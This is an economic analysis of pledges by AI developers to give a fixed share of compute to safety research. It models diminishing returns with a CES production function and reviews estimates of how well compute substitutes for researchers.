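# Marginal returns to pledging a fixed share of compute to AI safety

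## What a pledge of a fixed share of compute promises

A fixed-share pledge is a promise by a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) to give safety work a set percentage of its computing power, or "compute", however large the total becomes. Compute is measured in chip-hours or arithmetic operations. Safety work includes research into whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, and methods for catching and correcting them when they do not. The best-known pledge of this general kind came in 2023, when OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then. A group of prominent scientists has also asked developers to devote a third of their research budgets to safety work.

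A pledge of a fixed share of compute promises safety researchers a percentage of a company's chips, but nobody can tell from the percentage how much safety research will result. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and 50 safety researchers, and pledges 20 percent. The researchers get 20,000 chips, or 400 each. A year later, the company has tripled its fleet and hired five more safety researchers. It keeps its pledge, so they now have 60,000 chips, or nearly 1,100 each. But 55 people can think up, supervise and interpret only slightly more work than 50 could. They might use the extra chips to run experiments that were out of reach before or to repeat the old ones more times, or they might leave some idle.

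### What developers and safety researchers use compute for

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts them until the model produces useful output. The final training run produces the version customers use and can occupy a large number of chips for weeks or months. Before that run, researchers test ideas in experiments, many of which are trial training runs whose results they discard. Once the model is on sale, answering each customer request, which the industry calls inference, takes a little more compute. Developers also run monitors, programs (often AI models themselves) that read a model's output during use and block or flag the dangerous parts. The compute used for monitoring is called runtime safety compute, and it protects users of today's model but is not research.

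Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between inference and research and development (R&D, which includes training), with a higher share for R&D in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took 10 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and experiments took the other 90 percent. Neither estimate separates safety research from the rest.

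Safety projects differ enormously in how much compute they need. One team might want to know whether a new training method stops a large model from deceiving its users or only makes the deception harder to spot. The team would have to train the model with and without the method, vary the data, and repeat all this often enough to rule out chance. Results from a small model may not carry over, so every run needs a model near the size of the company's newest, and possibly thousands of chips. By contrast, a researcher who wants to trace how a small, freely available model predicts the next name in a sentence needs only one chip. That project takes months because somebody has to think of explanations, test them and notice when they fail, and a thousand more chips would hardly shorten it.

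The deception project is a near-frontier experiment, meaning a run large enough to teach researchers about the newest and largest models. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study AI research in general, not safety research, but their way of counting such experiments is useful here. They divide a company's research compute by the compute it spends on training its models, then allow for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. If a company triples both quantities, the number of near-frontier experiments it can run doesn't change. Unlike the researcher with the small model, a safety team that depends on near-frontier experiments might therefore need three times as many chips to do the same amount of work as last year.

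### Four choices in the wording

The value of a 20 percent pledge depends on its base, the total to which the percentage applies. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference. As an illustration, 20 percent would have been about $1.9 billion of all spending, $1.4 billion of all compute, or $0.8 billion of R&D compute.

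Even "research compute" can be defined in more than one way. For OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu rely on a press report of one dollar spent on research compute for every three on training, which would make research a quarter of the total. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that puts experiments at nine tenths. The two shares probably differ because the higher one includes as experiments any training that did not directly feed into a public product. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute that year, so the company could have defended either about $250 million or about $900 million as a fifth of its "research compute".

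The company must also choose between pledging a continuing share of its compute and pledging a fixed stock. Under a fixed-share pledge, the compute for safety grows with the company's total. A fixed-stock pledge is a percentage of the compute held on one date, so it becomes a smaller share as the total grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip) at the end of 2023 and about 1.74 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 total is about 21,000 H100s, or 1.2 percent of the 2025 total.

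The period over which the share is measured matters because a company can put off its contribution until the end. Suppose a company's compute quadruples every year and it promises safety work a fifth of its compute over four years. If it uses 1 unit in the first year, it uses 4, 16 and 64 in the following years, or 85 in all, and owes 17 units to safety work. It could give nothing for three years, then 27 percent of its compute in the fourth, and still keep its promise. Measuring the share every year or quarter would prevent such a long delay. If the pledge covers a fixed stock of compute, "a fifth of our compute over four years" could mean either a fifth of the chips running for all four years or one year's worth of those chips' time spread across the four.

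The last question is what counts as safety. Runtime monitoring is the largest item in doubt, because it grows automatically as customers use the product more. If inference takes half of a company's compute and monitoring takes a tenth as much as inference, monitoring uses 5 percent of all compute and fills a quarter of a 20 percent pledge without any research. Training a model to follow instructions is another borderline case, since it makes the model both safer and easier to sell. A loose definition encourages relabelling, which means counting existing or unrelated work as safety work to meet a pledge. If a company can relabel enough work, its pledge is not binding, because the company can meet it by doing only what it would have done anyway.

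The table applies these choices to a headline figure of 20 percent, using Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's fleet. It does not describe OpenAI's actual pledge.

| Meaning of "20 percent" | Chips for safety research at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| A fifth of the end-2023 fleet for one year, spread over four years | about 5,000 |
| A fifth of the end-2023 fleet, running throughout | about 21,000 |
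| A continuing fifth of R&D compute, if R&D is half the total | about 174,000 |
| A continuing fifth of all compute, with monitoring taking a quarter of it | about 261,000 |
| A continuing fifth of all compute, all of it for research | about 349,000 |

The largest figure is nearly seventy times the smallest.

### What one more chip is worth

Once its wording is settled, a pledge determines how many chips the safety staff receive, but not how useful those chips are to them. Economists have terms for describing that usefulness, which the example of a bakery can illustrate.

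Suppose a bakery has one baker and one oven, and the baker spends half the morning waiting for the oven. A second oven adds a lot of bread. A third adds less, and a tenth adds nothing, because one person cannot make enough dough to fill ten ovens. The marginal product of ovens is the extra bread from one more oven when the staff and everything else stay the same. It depends on the number of bakers, and hiring a second baker would make the third oven more useful. Inputs that raise each other's value like this and replace each other badly are complements. A kneading machine and the baker are substitutes, because the machine does work the baker would otherwise do by hand, and the owner can get the same dough with more machine time and less of the baker's time. Most pairs of inputs fall between these extremes, and economists measure where with the elasticity of substitution.

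If compute and researchers are complements, and a company adds chips to its safety team much faster than people, the marginal product of the team's compute falls and may come close to zero. The team then has surplus compute, meaning pledged compute for which it has no valuable use. Staff can always keep these chips busy by repeating an old experiment at ten times the size, even if they learn little from it, so high utilisation is weak evidence that a team needed its pledged compute.

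Unlike an oven, compute can also do some of the staff's work, by running AI systems that do research. The amount of this AI research labour depends on how much compute a company gives it. To the extent that such systems can do what human researchers do, compute becomes a substitute for scarce staff. Cunningham and colleagues, writing about AI research generally, point out a limit. If AI agents can help with only some parts of the research process, and compute for running them grows out of proportion to human labour, people become the bottleneck again and further compute for agents becomes less valuable.

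### How fast compute and staff have grown

All of this would matter little if developers hired as fast as they added chips. They have hired very fast, but not that fast.

OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses: about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that computing power grew about 17-fold over those two years, faster than electrical capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. The company had 770 employees in late 2023, according to The Information. By March 2026 it had around 4,500, roughly six times as many, and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to dearhueman.pages.dev's *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026), a second-hand summary of a Financial Times report. Dividing computing power by headcount gives about 130 H100-equivalents per employee at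 the start of the period and 390 at the end.

The best long series on Anthropic's compute is in dollars. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate about ninety times higher. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. Anthropic's staff grew about 18-fold over nearly the same period, from the 300 that The Information reported in late 2023 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026. The later figure comes from the company's registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Dollars are an imperfect stand-in for chips. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You notes that AI chips have historically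 become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, but that the price of an hour on a chip rose by about 30 percent in 2026, when supply was tight.

Estimates of staff growth vary with the source. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that staff at the leading developers grew by a factor of two to three a year between 2023 and 2025. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* gives annual growth factors of 2 for OpenAI, 2.4 for Anthropic and 1.4 for Google DeepMind, but using Epoch AI's headcounts changes OpenAI's to 1.7 and Anthropic's to 3. Epoch AI warns in the notes to its *AI companies* database that companies do not all count staff in the same way. Many of the new employees are also not researchers. Epoch AI found that over about a year, sales and related roles rose from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's open positions and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's. These figures cover vacancies rather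 than staff, but the shift suggests that growth in total headcount overstates growth in the number of people who can direct an experiment.

The gap exists because a company can add compute more easily than it can add researchers. With enough money, it can rent a data centre, and each new generation of chips provides more compute for the price. But it has to recruit researchers one at a time, and newcomers need guidance from experienced people who are already short of time.

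The size of the gap depends on which compute the pledge covers. Serving customers has absorbed a growing part of OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI puts the company's R&D compute spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, a 1.8-fold increase. OpenAI's staff grew at a similar rate, although each dollar also bought somewhat more compute. Compute pledged as a share of R&D compute alone would have outgrown the workforce much more slowly than compute pledged as a share of the total.

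Compute also won't necessarily keep quadrupling each year. You expected in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic would each roughly quadruple their compute again that year, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's analysis implies that once they have little share left to gain, keeping up that pace would require the industry's capital spending, already near $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually.

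None of these headcounts separates safety researchers from other employees, but the effect of a pledge depends heavily on how quickly the number of safety researchers grows. At a company whose compute quadruples each year, a safety team that doubles each year would have sixteen times as much compute per researcher after four years of a fixed-share pledge. If the team tripled each year instead, it would have about three times as much per researcher.

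## Theory: why extra compute is worth less when staff do not grow

A team with sixteen times as much compute per researcher won't do sixteen times as much research. How much more it does depends on how easily compute can substitute for researchers. Economists standardly model this with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, which Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced in 1961 for capital and labour, as *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) recounts. Whitfill and Wu apply it to AI research by replacing capital with compute. Applying it to safety research is a further step, because safety teams may depend on compute more or less than AI researchers in general.

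### The production function

A production function gives the most output that a team can get from its inputs. This one has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

F(K, L) = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the safety team's compute, L is its number of researchers, and F is the amount of research they do. The weight a, a number between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute relative to staff. The elasticity of substitution between compute and staff is σ. If compute per researcher rises by σ percent, one more researcher becomes about 1 percent more valuable relative to one more chip. When σ is low, the relative value of researchers therefore rises quickly as chips are added. The symbol ρ is σ rewritten to keep the formula short.

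If compute and staff both double, F doubles, so any fall in the value of compute comes from staff growing more slowly than compute. Whitfill and Wu also allow for people working in parallel to duplicate some of each other's work, so that twice the research effort may bring less than twice the progress. The examples below leave out this duplication.

To find the marginal product of compute, differentiate F with respect to K and hold L fixed. Write S for the sum inside the outer brackets, so that F = S^(1/ρ). By the chain rule, the derivative is (1/ρ)S^(1/ρ − 1), from the outer power, times aρK^(ρ − 1), from the sum. The factors 1/ρ and ρ cancel. Since S = F^ρ, the remaining power of S equals F^(1 − ρ), and 1 − ρ equals 1/σ. This leaves

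marginal product of compute = a(F/K)^(1/σ)

F/K is research per unit of compute. When compute grows and staff do not, F rises more slowly than K, so F/K falls. The exponent 1/σ magnifies or softens the fall. If σ = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so halving F/K cuts the marginal product to a quarter of its previous value. If σ = 2, the exponent is one half, so the same halving cuts it to 71 percent. This is why Miller (2008), in *An Assessment of CES and Cobb-Douglas Production Functions*, a working paper for the US Congressional Budget Office, describes σ as an index of how quickly diminishing returns set in when one input outgrows the other.

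### Sixteen times the compute, same staff

Take the company from the earlier example, with 100,000 chips, 50 safety researchers and a 20 percent pledge. Let K = 1 stand for the 20,000 pledged chips and L = 1 for the 50 researchers, so that first-year research output is also 1, and set a at 0.5. The company quadruples its fleet each year, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025. It keeps its pledge but hires no more safety researchers. K rises to 4 in the second year and 16 in the third, when the same 50 people have 320,000 chips.

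| σ | Output, K = 1 | Output, K = 4 | Output, K = 16 | Marginal product, K = 1 | Marginal product, K = 4 | Marginal product, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1 | 1.6 | 1.88 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.007 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 1 | 2.25 | 6.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.31 |

For σ = 0.5, the production function simplifies to F = 2KL/(K + L). K/(K + L) cannot exceed 1 however large K becomes, so output cannot exceed 2. The 50 researchers reach 94 percent of that limit by the third year, and another 20,000 chips would then raise their output by less than 1 percent of their first-year output.

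At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, F = K^a L^(1 − a), in which output has no ceiling as compute grows. With equal weights, F is the square root of KL, so each quadrupling of compute alone doubles output and halves the marginal product of compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a function of this type for AI research in general, with exponents of 0.45 on compute and 0.55 on labour. Quadrupling compute alone then raises output by 87 percent.

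When σ = 2, the marginal product of compute still falls as compute grows, but in the example it never drops below 0.25, half its starting value. A company in that position could keep adding chips for years without hiring and still get a decent return.

If σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions and F is the smaller of K and L. Each researcher can use at most 400 chips, so output stays at 1 and the other 300,000 chips add nothing. At the other extreme, if σ is infinite, F is 0.5K + 0.5L, the marginal product stays at 0.5, and output reaches 8.5 in the third year. That would require chips to do research without people, which is possible only to the extent that AI can replace human staff in research.

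Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ for AI research fall on opposite sides of 1, so they don't settle which row of the table applies. Even if σ were known to be below 1, the ceiling on output would depend heavily on its exact value. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates ceilings for the reverse case, in which AI labour grows without limit and compute stays fixed. With equal weights the function is symmetrical, so the same ceilings apply to unlimited compute and fixed staff. The ceiling is 2 at σ = 0.5, 4 at about 0.67 and 32 at about 0.83. With σ at 0.83, output in the third year of the example would be 3.3, which is far below the ceiling of 32 but not far below the 4 of the Cobb-Douglas row, so a company could hardly tell from two years of its own results that a ceiling existed.

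Forethought also gives reasons not to apply the formula over so wide a range. Economists often estimate σ in settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, but in the example it varies sixteenfold. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, possibly because firms reorganise around whichever input has become more plentiful. A safety team that expects its compute to keep quadrupling might move to methods that need less human attention per chip. The σ = 0.5 row is therefore more believable for a sudden increase in compute than for a pledge announced years ahead.

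### A team that starts short of chips

The table is also based on a team that began with a sensible balance of chips and people. If the 50 researchers had instead started with only 1,250 chips, a sixteenth of the balanced amount, two quadruplings would raise their output more than eightfold, from 0.12 to 1, even with σ = 0.5. The marginal product would still be 0.5 at the end, whereas the same growth from a balanced start leaves extra compute with almost no value.

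Researchers report different shortages. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute that trains its own models, reports in *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* (2026) that about 150 researchers share thousands of chips and request two to three times as many as it has. Some of this demand may be of low value, since people ask freely for things they don't pay for. In *Resource Democratization*, a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, respondents were more concerned about shortages of talent and data than about compute. Neither source covers safety teams at the largest developers, but Ai2's researchers could clearly use more chips, and a safety team with as few might be able to as well.

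### Switched off, waiting or wasted

Once the marginal product approaches zero, the team has surplus compute. Some chips may be switched off, unassigned, or idle until somebody designs an experiment. Others may be running all day on work from which the team learns almost nothing.

Usage figures are reliable only for identifying chips that are not assigned to a job. The simplest is occupancy, the share of available time that chips are assigned to some job. Researchers at Ai2 had trouble getting chips quickly when they needed to fix a bug, so some of them held chips in reserve by running jobs that did nothing. Those chips counted as occupied. After Ai2 replaced its job-scheduling software, 90 percent of debugging jobs started within 30 seconds, down from two hours. Although the chips had moved to different work, occupancy was 98 percent both before and after the change, according to *Ai2의 GPU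 인프라 개선 사례* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the project.

Utilisation is a finer measure. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) defines it as the share of time a chip spends executing any program, and finds that about three quarters of jobs on the supercomputer Polaris use their chips for half of their running time or less. Measuring utilisation would reveal a job that holds chips but does nothing, though not whether an idle chip is waiting for a researcher or for data from another machine. The Information reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was getting about 11 percent of the arithmetic that its roughly 500,000 chips could in theory perform, and that rivals struggled to pass 40 percent. The gap arises partly because researchers stop to analyse results and decide what to try next, and partly because it is technically difficult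 to keep so many chips working together.

Low utilisation doesn't show that people have enough chips. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) describes a cluster where utilisation averaged 29 percent over ten days, yet the median job that needed several chips waited two days to start. Staff can also fake high utilisation. Ai2 retells a story about a search company that gave teams their own machines only if they could guarantee heavy use, so engineers added infinite loops to their programs.

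Usage data can't show whether an experiment is worth running, so somebody has to judge the research. One practical test is to ask a safety team which experiments it would drop if it lost a tenth of its chips. If it would drop only repeats that nobody was waiting for, the team has surplus compute, however high its utilisation.

### What a company can do with the surplus

The company can leave the chips idle, which satisfies a pledge measured in chips reserved for safety but not one measured in chip-hours used. It still pays for hardware that produces no research, and for some electricity. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes chips that keep drawing power while doing almost no useful work during a job. Setting chips aside can waste capacity even when people want it. *DeepShare* (2026) examines a university cluster of 219 chips in which each group had a fixed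 monthly quota. Groups used their quotas in bursts followed by quiet periods, while other jobs waited because of quota limits. Average utilisation over the week was 19.8 percent. A company that enforced a safety pledge by reserving hardware could easily waste capacity in the same way.

Lending the chips to other teams avoids that waste. *No Idle GPUs*, from the AI video company Runway, describes such a system. Each team has a reserved quota, jobs from a shared queue run on whatever part of it is idle, and the software interrupts those jobs when the team wants its chips back. Utilisation rose by more than 20 percentage points. Under this system, a pledge gives the safety team first claim on its share of compute. The team loses little as long as it gets its chips back promptly, but the company can use most of the pledged compute for products. Outsiders can't see this from the reserved figure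 alone, so a company that lends should publish how much compute its safety team actually used.

Lending works worst when everybody wants chips at once, for example just before a model's release, when safety researchers may need to test it while its developers are still training it. Ai2 dealt with this by giving teams budgets of chip time instead of particular chips. According to the Korean summary, teams in a 30-day trial received 98 percent of the time they were due overall, and the worst-served of 15 allocations received 90 percent. A company could meet a fixed share in the same way, letting the safety team use half its chips one week and almost none the next.

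The company can also run larger experiments, which changes the calculation most. In a second version of their production function, Whitfill and Wu replace K with the number of near-frontier experiments, E = xK/T. Here T is training compute, and x adjusts for smaller runs. If runs a thousandth of the full size are enough, x is 1,000. Suppose that T and the pledged compute both quadruple every year, and that E is measured in units that make it start at 1. After two years the 50 people have sixteen times the compute, but E is still 1, and so is their research output.

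That return looks better when compared with what would have happened otherwise. With σ = 0.5, a team that kept only its original 20,000 chips would see E shrink to a sixteenth and its output fall to 0.12. The marginal product of compute with the full share is 0.03 in the third year, more than four times the 0.007 in the table, because the team has no surplus of experiments. A fixed share only preserves the capacity of a team whose work depends on near-frontier runs, but the team would lose most of that capacity if its stock of chips stayed fixed.

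Forethought doubts that research depends on such runs to this extent. Over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so developers could run fewer near-frontier experiments. Forethought argues that progress in algorithms would have slowed if these experiments had been a bottleneck. This argument is good for research that makes models more capable, but weaker for safety questions about behaviour that may appear only in the largest models.

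Hiring addresses the cause of the compute surplus, which is that staff did not grow. If the company doubles the team to 100 people in the third year, output at σ = 0.5 rises from 1.88 to 3.56, and the marginal product of compute more than triples, from 0.007 to 0.025. Output rises less where chips replace people more easily, from 4 to 5.66 in the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1) and from 6.25 to 7.33 at σ = 2. Before any hiring, the marginal product of a unit of staff (50 people) is 256 times that of a unit of compute (20,000 chips) at σ = 0.5, 16 times at σ = 1, and 4 times at σ = 2. These figures are upper limits because they assume that new staff are as good as existing staff and do not duplicate their work. A pledge stated only in compute does not make the company hire, even where the pledged chips would need more staff to be useful.

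### What the same compute would do elsewhere

A low marginal product in safety research is a reason to move chips only if they would be worth more elsewhere. Returns to compute also fall in capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, review studies in which a model's error rate falls as a power of the compute that developers use. If ten times the compute cuts errors by a fifth, cutting them by another fifth takes a hundred times the original amount. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) finds diminishing returns to data, compute and model size taken together in nearly all of the small and medium-sized image-recognition systems it analyses, although returns fall more slowly on harder tasks. Both results concern the performance of trained models, not the output of a research team,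 but they rule out assuming that every chip used for capabilities work is worth as much as the last.

In the running example, suppose the company's other 80,000 chips go to 200 capabilities researchers, so that both teams have 400 chips per person, and that σ is 0.5 for both. If neither team hires and each team's compute quadruples every year, the marginal product of compute falls to 0.007 for both after two years. An extra chip then adds equally little to either team's research, so the company gains nothing by moving chips from safety to capabilities. If instead the capabilities team doubles every year, to 800 people, while the safety team stays at 50, capabilities researchers have 1,600 chips each in the third year and safety researchers have 6,400. One more chip then adds about twelve times as much to capabilities research as to safety research.

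The theoretical case against a fixed share therefore depends on safety staff growing more slowly than the company's other researchers. If both groups grow at the same rate, falling returns alone do not justify cutting the safety share.

Whether the twelvefold gap means that compute is misallocated depends on how much each kind of research is worth. A company might value a unit of each equally, while people outside it might consider the safety research twelve times as important, and for them the existing split would be about right. Anyone who thinks that capabilities are advancing too fast would also count taking compute away from capabilities research as a benefit in itself. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log and disclose their compute by use, so that outsiders could verify a deliberate slowdown. In their illustration, capabilities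 research falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute and serving customers takes 51 percent. For people who want such a slowdown, giving a safety team surplus chips does some good because it keeps them out of capabilities work, though the company could achieve the same by using them to serve customers.

A pledge is harder to justify when the alternative is using the compute to serve customers. A developer with more demand than it can meet earns about as much from the next chip as from the last, until it has served everyone willing to pay. Even a developer without such demand can rent its chips out. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, which has built large data centres for AI, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. The rental price is a minimum cost for surplus safety compute, since the company could have that money instead. That price could fall if more developers rent out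 spare capacity, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* (2026) cites brokers who say that some AI startups are quietly trying to do so.

The value of the last chip understates the value of the whole pledge. In the third year of the example with σ = 0.5, one more unit of compute adds 0.007 to research output, but the average over all 16 units is 0.12, seventeen times as much. If the company would have given its safety team one unit anyway, the pledge supplied the other 15 and raised output from 1 to 1.88. An auditor who found the newest 20,000 chips doing nothing useful might call the pledge a failure, even though the pledge had nearly doubled the amount of safety research.

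The auditor could fairly object to the size of the pledge. In the third year, 5 percent of the company's 1.6 million chips would have produced 1.6 units of research, 85 percent of what the pledged 20 percent produced. If σ were 2, the same cut would have reduced the company's safety research by almost two thirds.

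## Statistical estimates: can compute stand in for researchers?

Whether 5 percent of a company's chips would do nearly as much for safety research as 20 percent depends on σ, which nobody can observe directly. Economists infer it from how companies change what they buy when prices change. Whitfill and Wu did this for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, using 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Their estimates are for AI research in general.

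### Inferring σ from what companies buy

Over that decade, the price of computation fell steeply relative to researchers' pay. The more easily a company can do research with chips instead of people, the more it should have increased its compute per researcher in response.

Whitfill and Wu assume that each company does its research at the lowest possible cost. Write w for the cost of a researcher and r for the price of a unit of compute. At the lowest cost, a dollar spent on researchers must add as much research as a dollar spent on compute, because otherwise the company could move money from one to the other and get more for it. The marginal products of researchers and compute must therefore stand in the ratio w/r. The marginal product of compute is a(F/K)^(1/σ), as derived earlier, and the same steps give (1 − a)(F/L)^(1/σ) for researchers. Dividing the one by the other removes F:

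w/r = ((1 − a)/a) × (K/L)^(1/σ)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + σ ln(a/(1 − a))

The last term is a constant, so σ is the slope of the line that relates compute per employee to relative prices, both in logarithms. If chips halve in price relative to researchers, a company with σ = 0.5 buys 41 percent more compute per employee. With σ = 1 it buys twice as much, and with σ = 2.58 it buys six times as much.

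Whitfill and Wu also estimate the version in which research depends on near-frontier experiments. Each experiment needs compute in proportion to the company's training compute, T, so experiments become more expensive whenever T grows faster than chips get cheaper. To account for this, they add ln T to the regression.

### One history, two answers

For raw compute, the estimate is σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and researchers look like strong substitutes. For near-frontier experiments, the estimate is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Theory rules out a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that experiments and researchers are useful only in fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu also report larger standard errors from simulations. Even with those, the 95 percent range is about 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and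 below about 0.7 for experiments, so the two ranges stay on opposite sides of 1.

A simplified history can produce both answers. Suppose that the price of chips halves, pay stays the same, and a company with a constant staff increases both its research compute and its training compute sixfold. Raw compute per researcher rises sixfold as its price halves, which implies σ = 2.58. But each near-frontier experiment now needs six times the compute at half the price, so it costs three times as much. The company still runs as many experiments per researcher as before, despite the tripled price, which implies σ = 0. The answers differ only because of the assumption about what researchers need, either chips or experiments near the size of the newest model.

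Either result is plausible. Researchers can save compute by designing experiments carefully, choosing which ones to run, and trying ideas on small models. But they eventually have to test an idea at scale, and careful thought can't replace that test.

### What each answer would mean for a pledge

If small experiments are enough, raw compute is the right input, and a fixed-share pledge gives each researcher more of it every year. In the earlier example, compute for 50 safety researchers grows sixteenfold in two years. With σ at 2.58 and equal weights, their output rises 6.8-fold, and one more chip still adds 72 percent as much output as it did at the start, so the team has no significant surplus of compute.

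If useful experiments must grow with the largest models, pledging a fixed share of compute doesn't supply extra experiments as long as training compute grows in step with the company's fleet. The growth of compute alone therefore doesn't create a surplus of experiments, which limits the harm to a pledge from a σ near zero, where extra experiments would be worth nothing without extra staff. Whitfill and Wu point out that more efficient algorithms don't change this, because they make training compute and research compute more productive by the same factor.

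Neither headline estimate therefore implies that a fixed share will give a safety team more compute than it can use. That would require small experiments combined with a low σ, or training runs that grow more slowly than the company's fleet. If the fleet grows sixteenfold and training compute only fourfold, a constant share can run four times as many near-frontier experiments. If σ is also zero and the team doesn't hire, three quarters of the pledged compute will be surplus. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. OpenAI's fleet recently grew at about the same rate, but data on training compute since 2024 are scarce.

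In the near-frontier case, with σ at zero, a team that doubles in size while its number of experiments stays the same produces no more research than before. To make use of the new staff, the company would have to raise the safety share from 20 to 40 percent, and to 80 percent after another doubling, so a fixed percentage is too small for a growing team.

### Weak points in the data

The near-frontier estimate has the more serious flaw. Companies don't publish their research compute year by year, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The regression is meant to estimate how companies trade experiments against staff, but with that ratio fixed, the number of near-frontier experiments stays constant and only the staff numbers vary. They concede in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong"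 if the ratio has changed a lot.

The same assumption, that research compute is one third of training compute, makes the near-frontier version look better than it is. The regression explains 98 percent of the variation, but a close fit is almost guaranteed because training compute appears on both sides of the equation. Whitfill and Wu also argue that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ, but it fell from 2.58 to −0.10. The assumption weakens this argument too, because the research compute in the data is calculated from training compute.

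The figure of one third is doubtful. According to Epoch AI, the underlying reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI had spread the cost of research compute over several years. If it used two years, the true figure was $2 billion, or two thirds of training. It is also unknown how OpenAI separates the two categories. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) covers only final training runs. These took roughly 10 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its competitor MiniMax. For each dollar spent on final runs, the companies spent roughly $9, $7 and $3.50 respectively on other R&D compute.

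Such a large error would not bias the estimate if it were the same every year, because the regression uses proportional changes within each company. But if research compute grew faster than training compute while chips were getting cheaper, the raw-compute estimate of σ is too low, and if it grew more slowly, the estimate is too high. The figures from Denain and Wu cover only about one year per company, so they can't show whether the error changed over time.

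Whitfill and Wu reran both regressions in several ways:

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below 1, so in that row compute and researchers are mild complements. This matters for a pledge because, with σ = 0.89, one more chip after the sixteenfold increase in compute would add only 19 percent as much as at the start, compared with 72 percent under the main estimate. The 50 researchers would by then have 3.6 times their original output. The estimate for 2020 onwards, 1.49, has a standard error of 0.67, which is too large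 to tell whether compute and researchers are substitutes or complements.

Compute prices are hard to determine because the companies' contracts are private. Whitfill and Wu used rental rates from each company's cloud provider and guessed which chips the company used each year. Their best data on pay come from financial statements, which cover DeepMind until 2023 and OpenAI only from 2016 to 2018. They filled the gaps with data from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.

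Their headcounts include all employees, from researchers to sales staff. This biases the estimate unless researchers were a constant fraction of employees, which seems unlikely for OpenAI because it was a small research laboratory in 2016 and was selling a mass-market product by 2024. If researchers became a smaller fraction, compute per researcher rose faster than compute per employee, and the true σ for raw compute is higher than 2.58.

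A shortage of researchers would push the estimate the other way. The method assumes a company could hire as many people as it wanted at the going rate. If good candidates were scarce, companies may have bought chips because they had nobody to hire, and the regression would mistakenly show that chips substitute easily for researchers. The assumption could be even less accurate for safety teams, which recruit from a smaller pool.

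Prices and purchases also influence each other. If researchers get better at using large amounts of compute, their employer has reason to pay them more and buy them more chips, even if chips can't replace anyone. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the part of the change in relative prices predicted by local wages for skilled workers. The results, in the last row of the table, hardly changed, although local wages predict relative prices less reliably in the near-frontier version.

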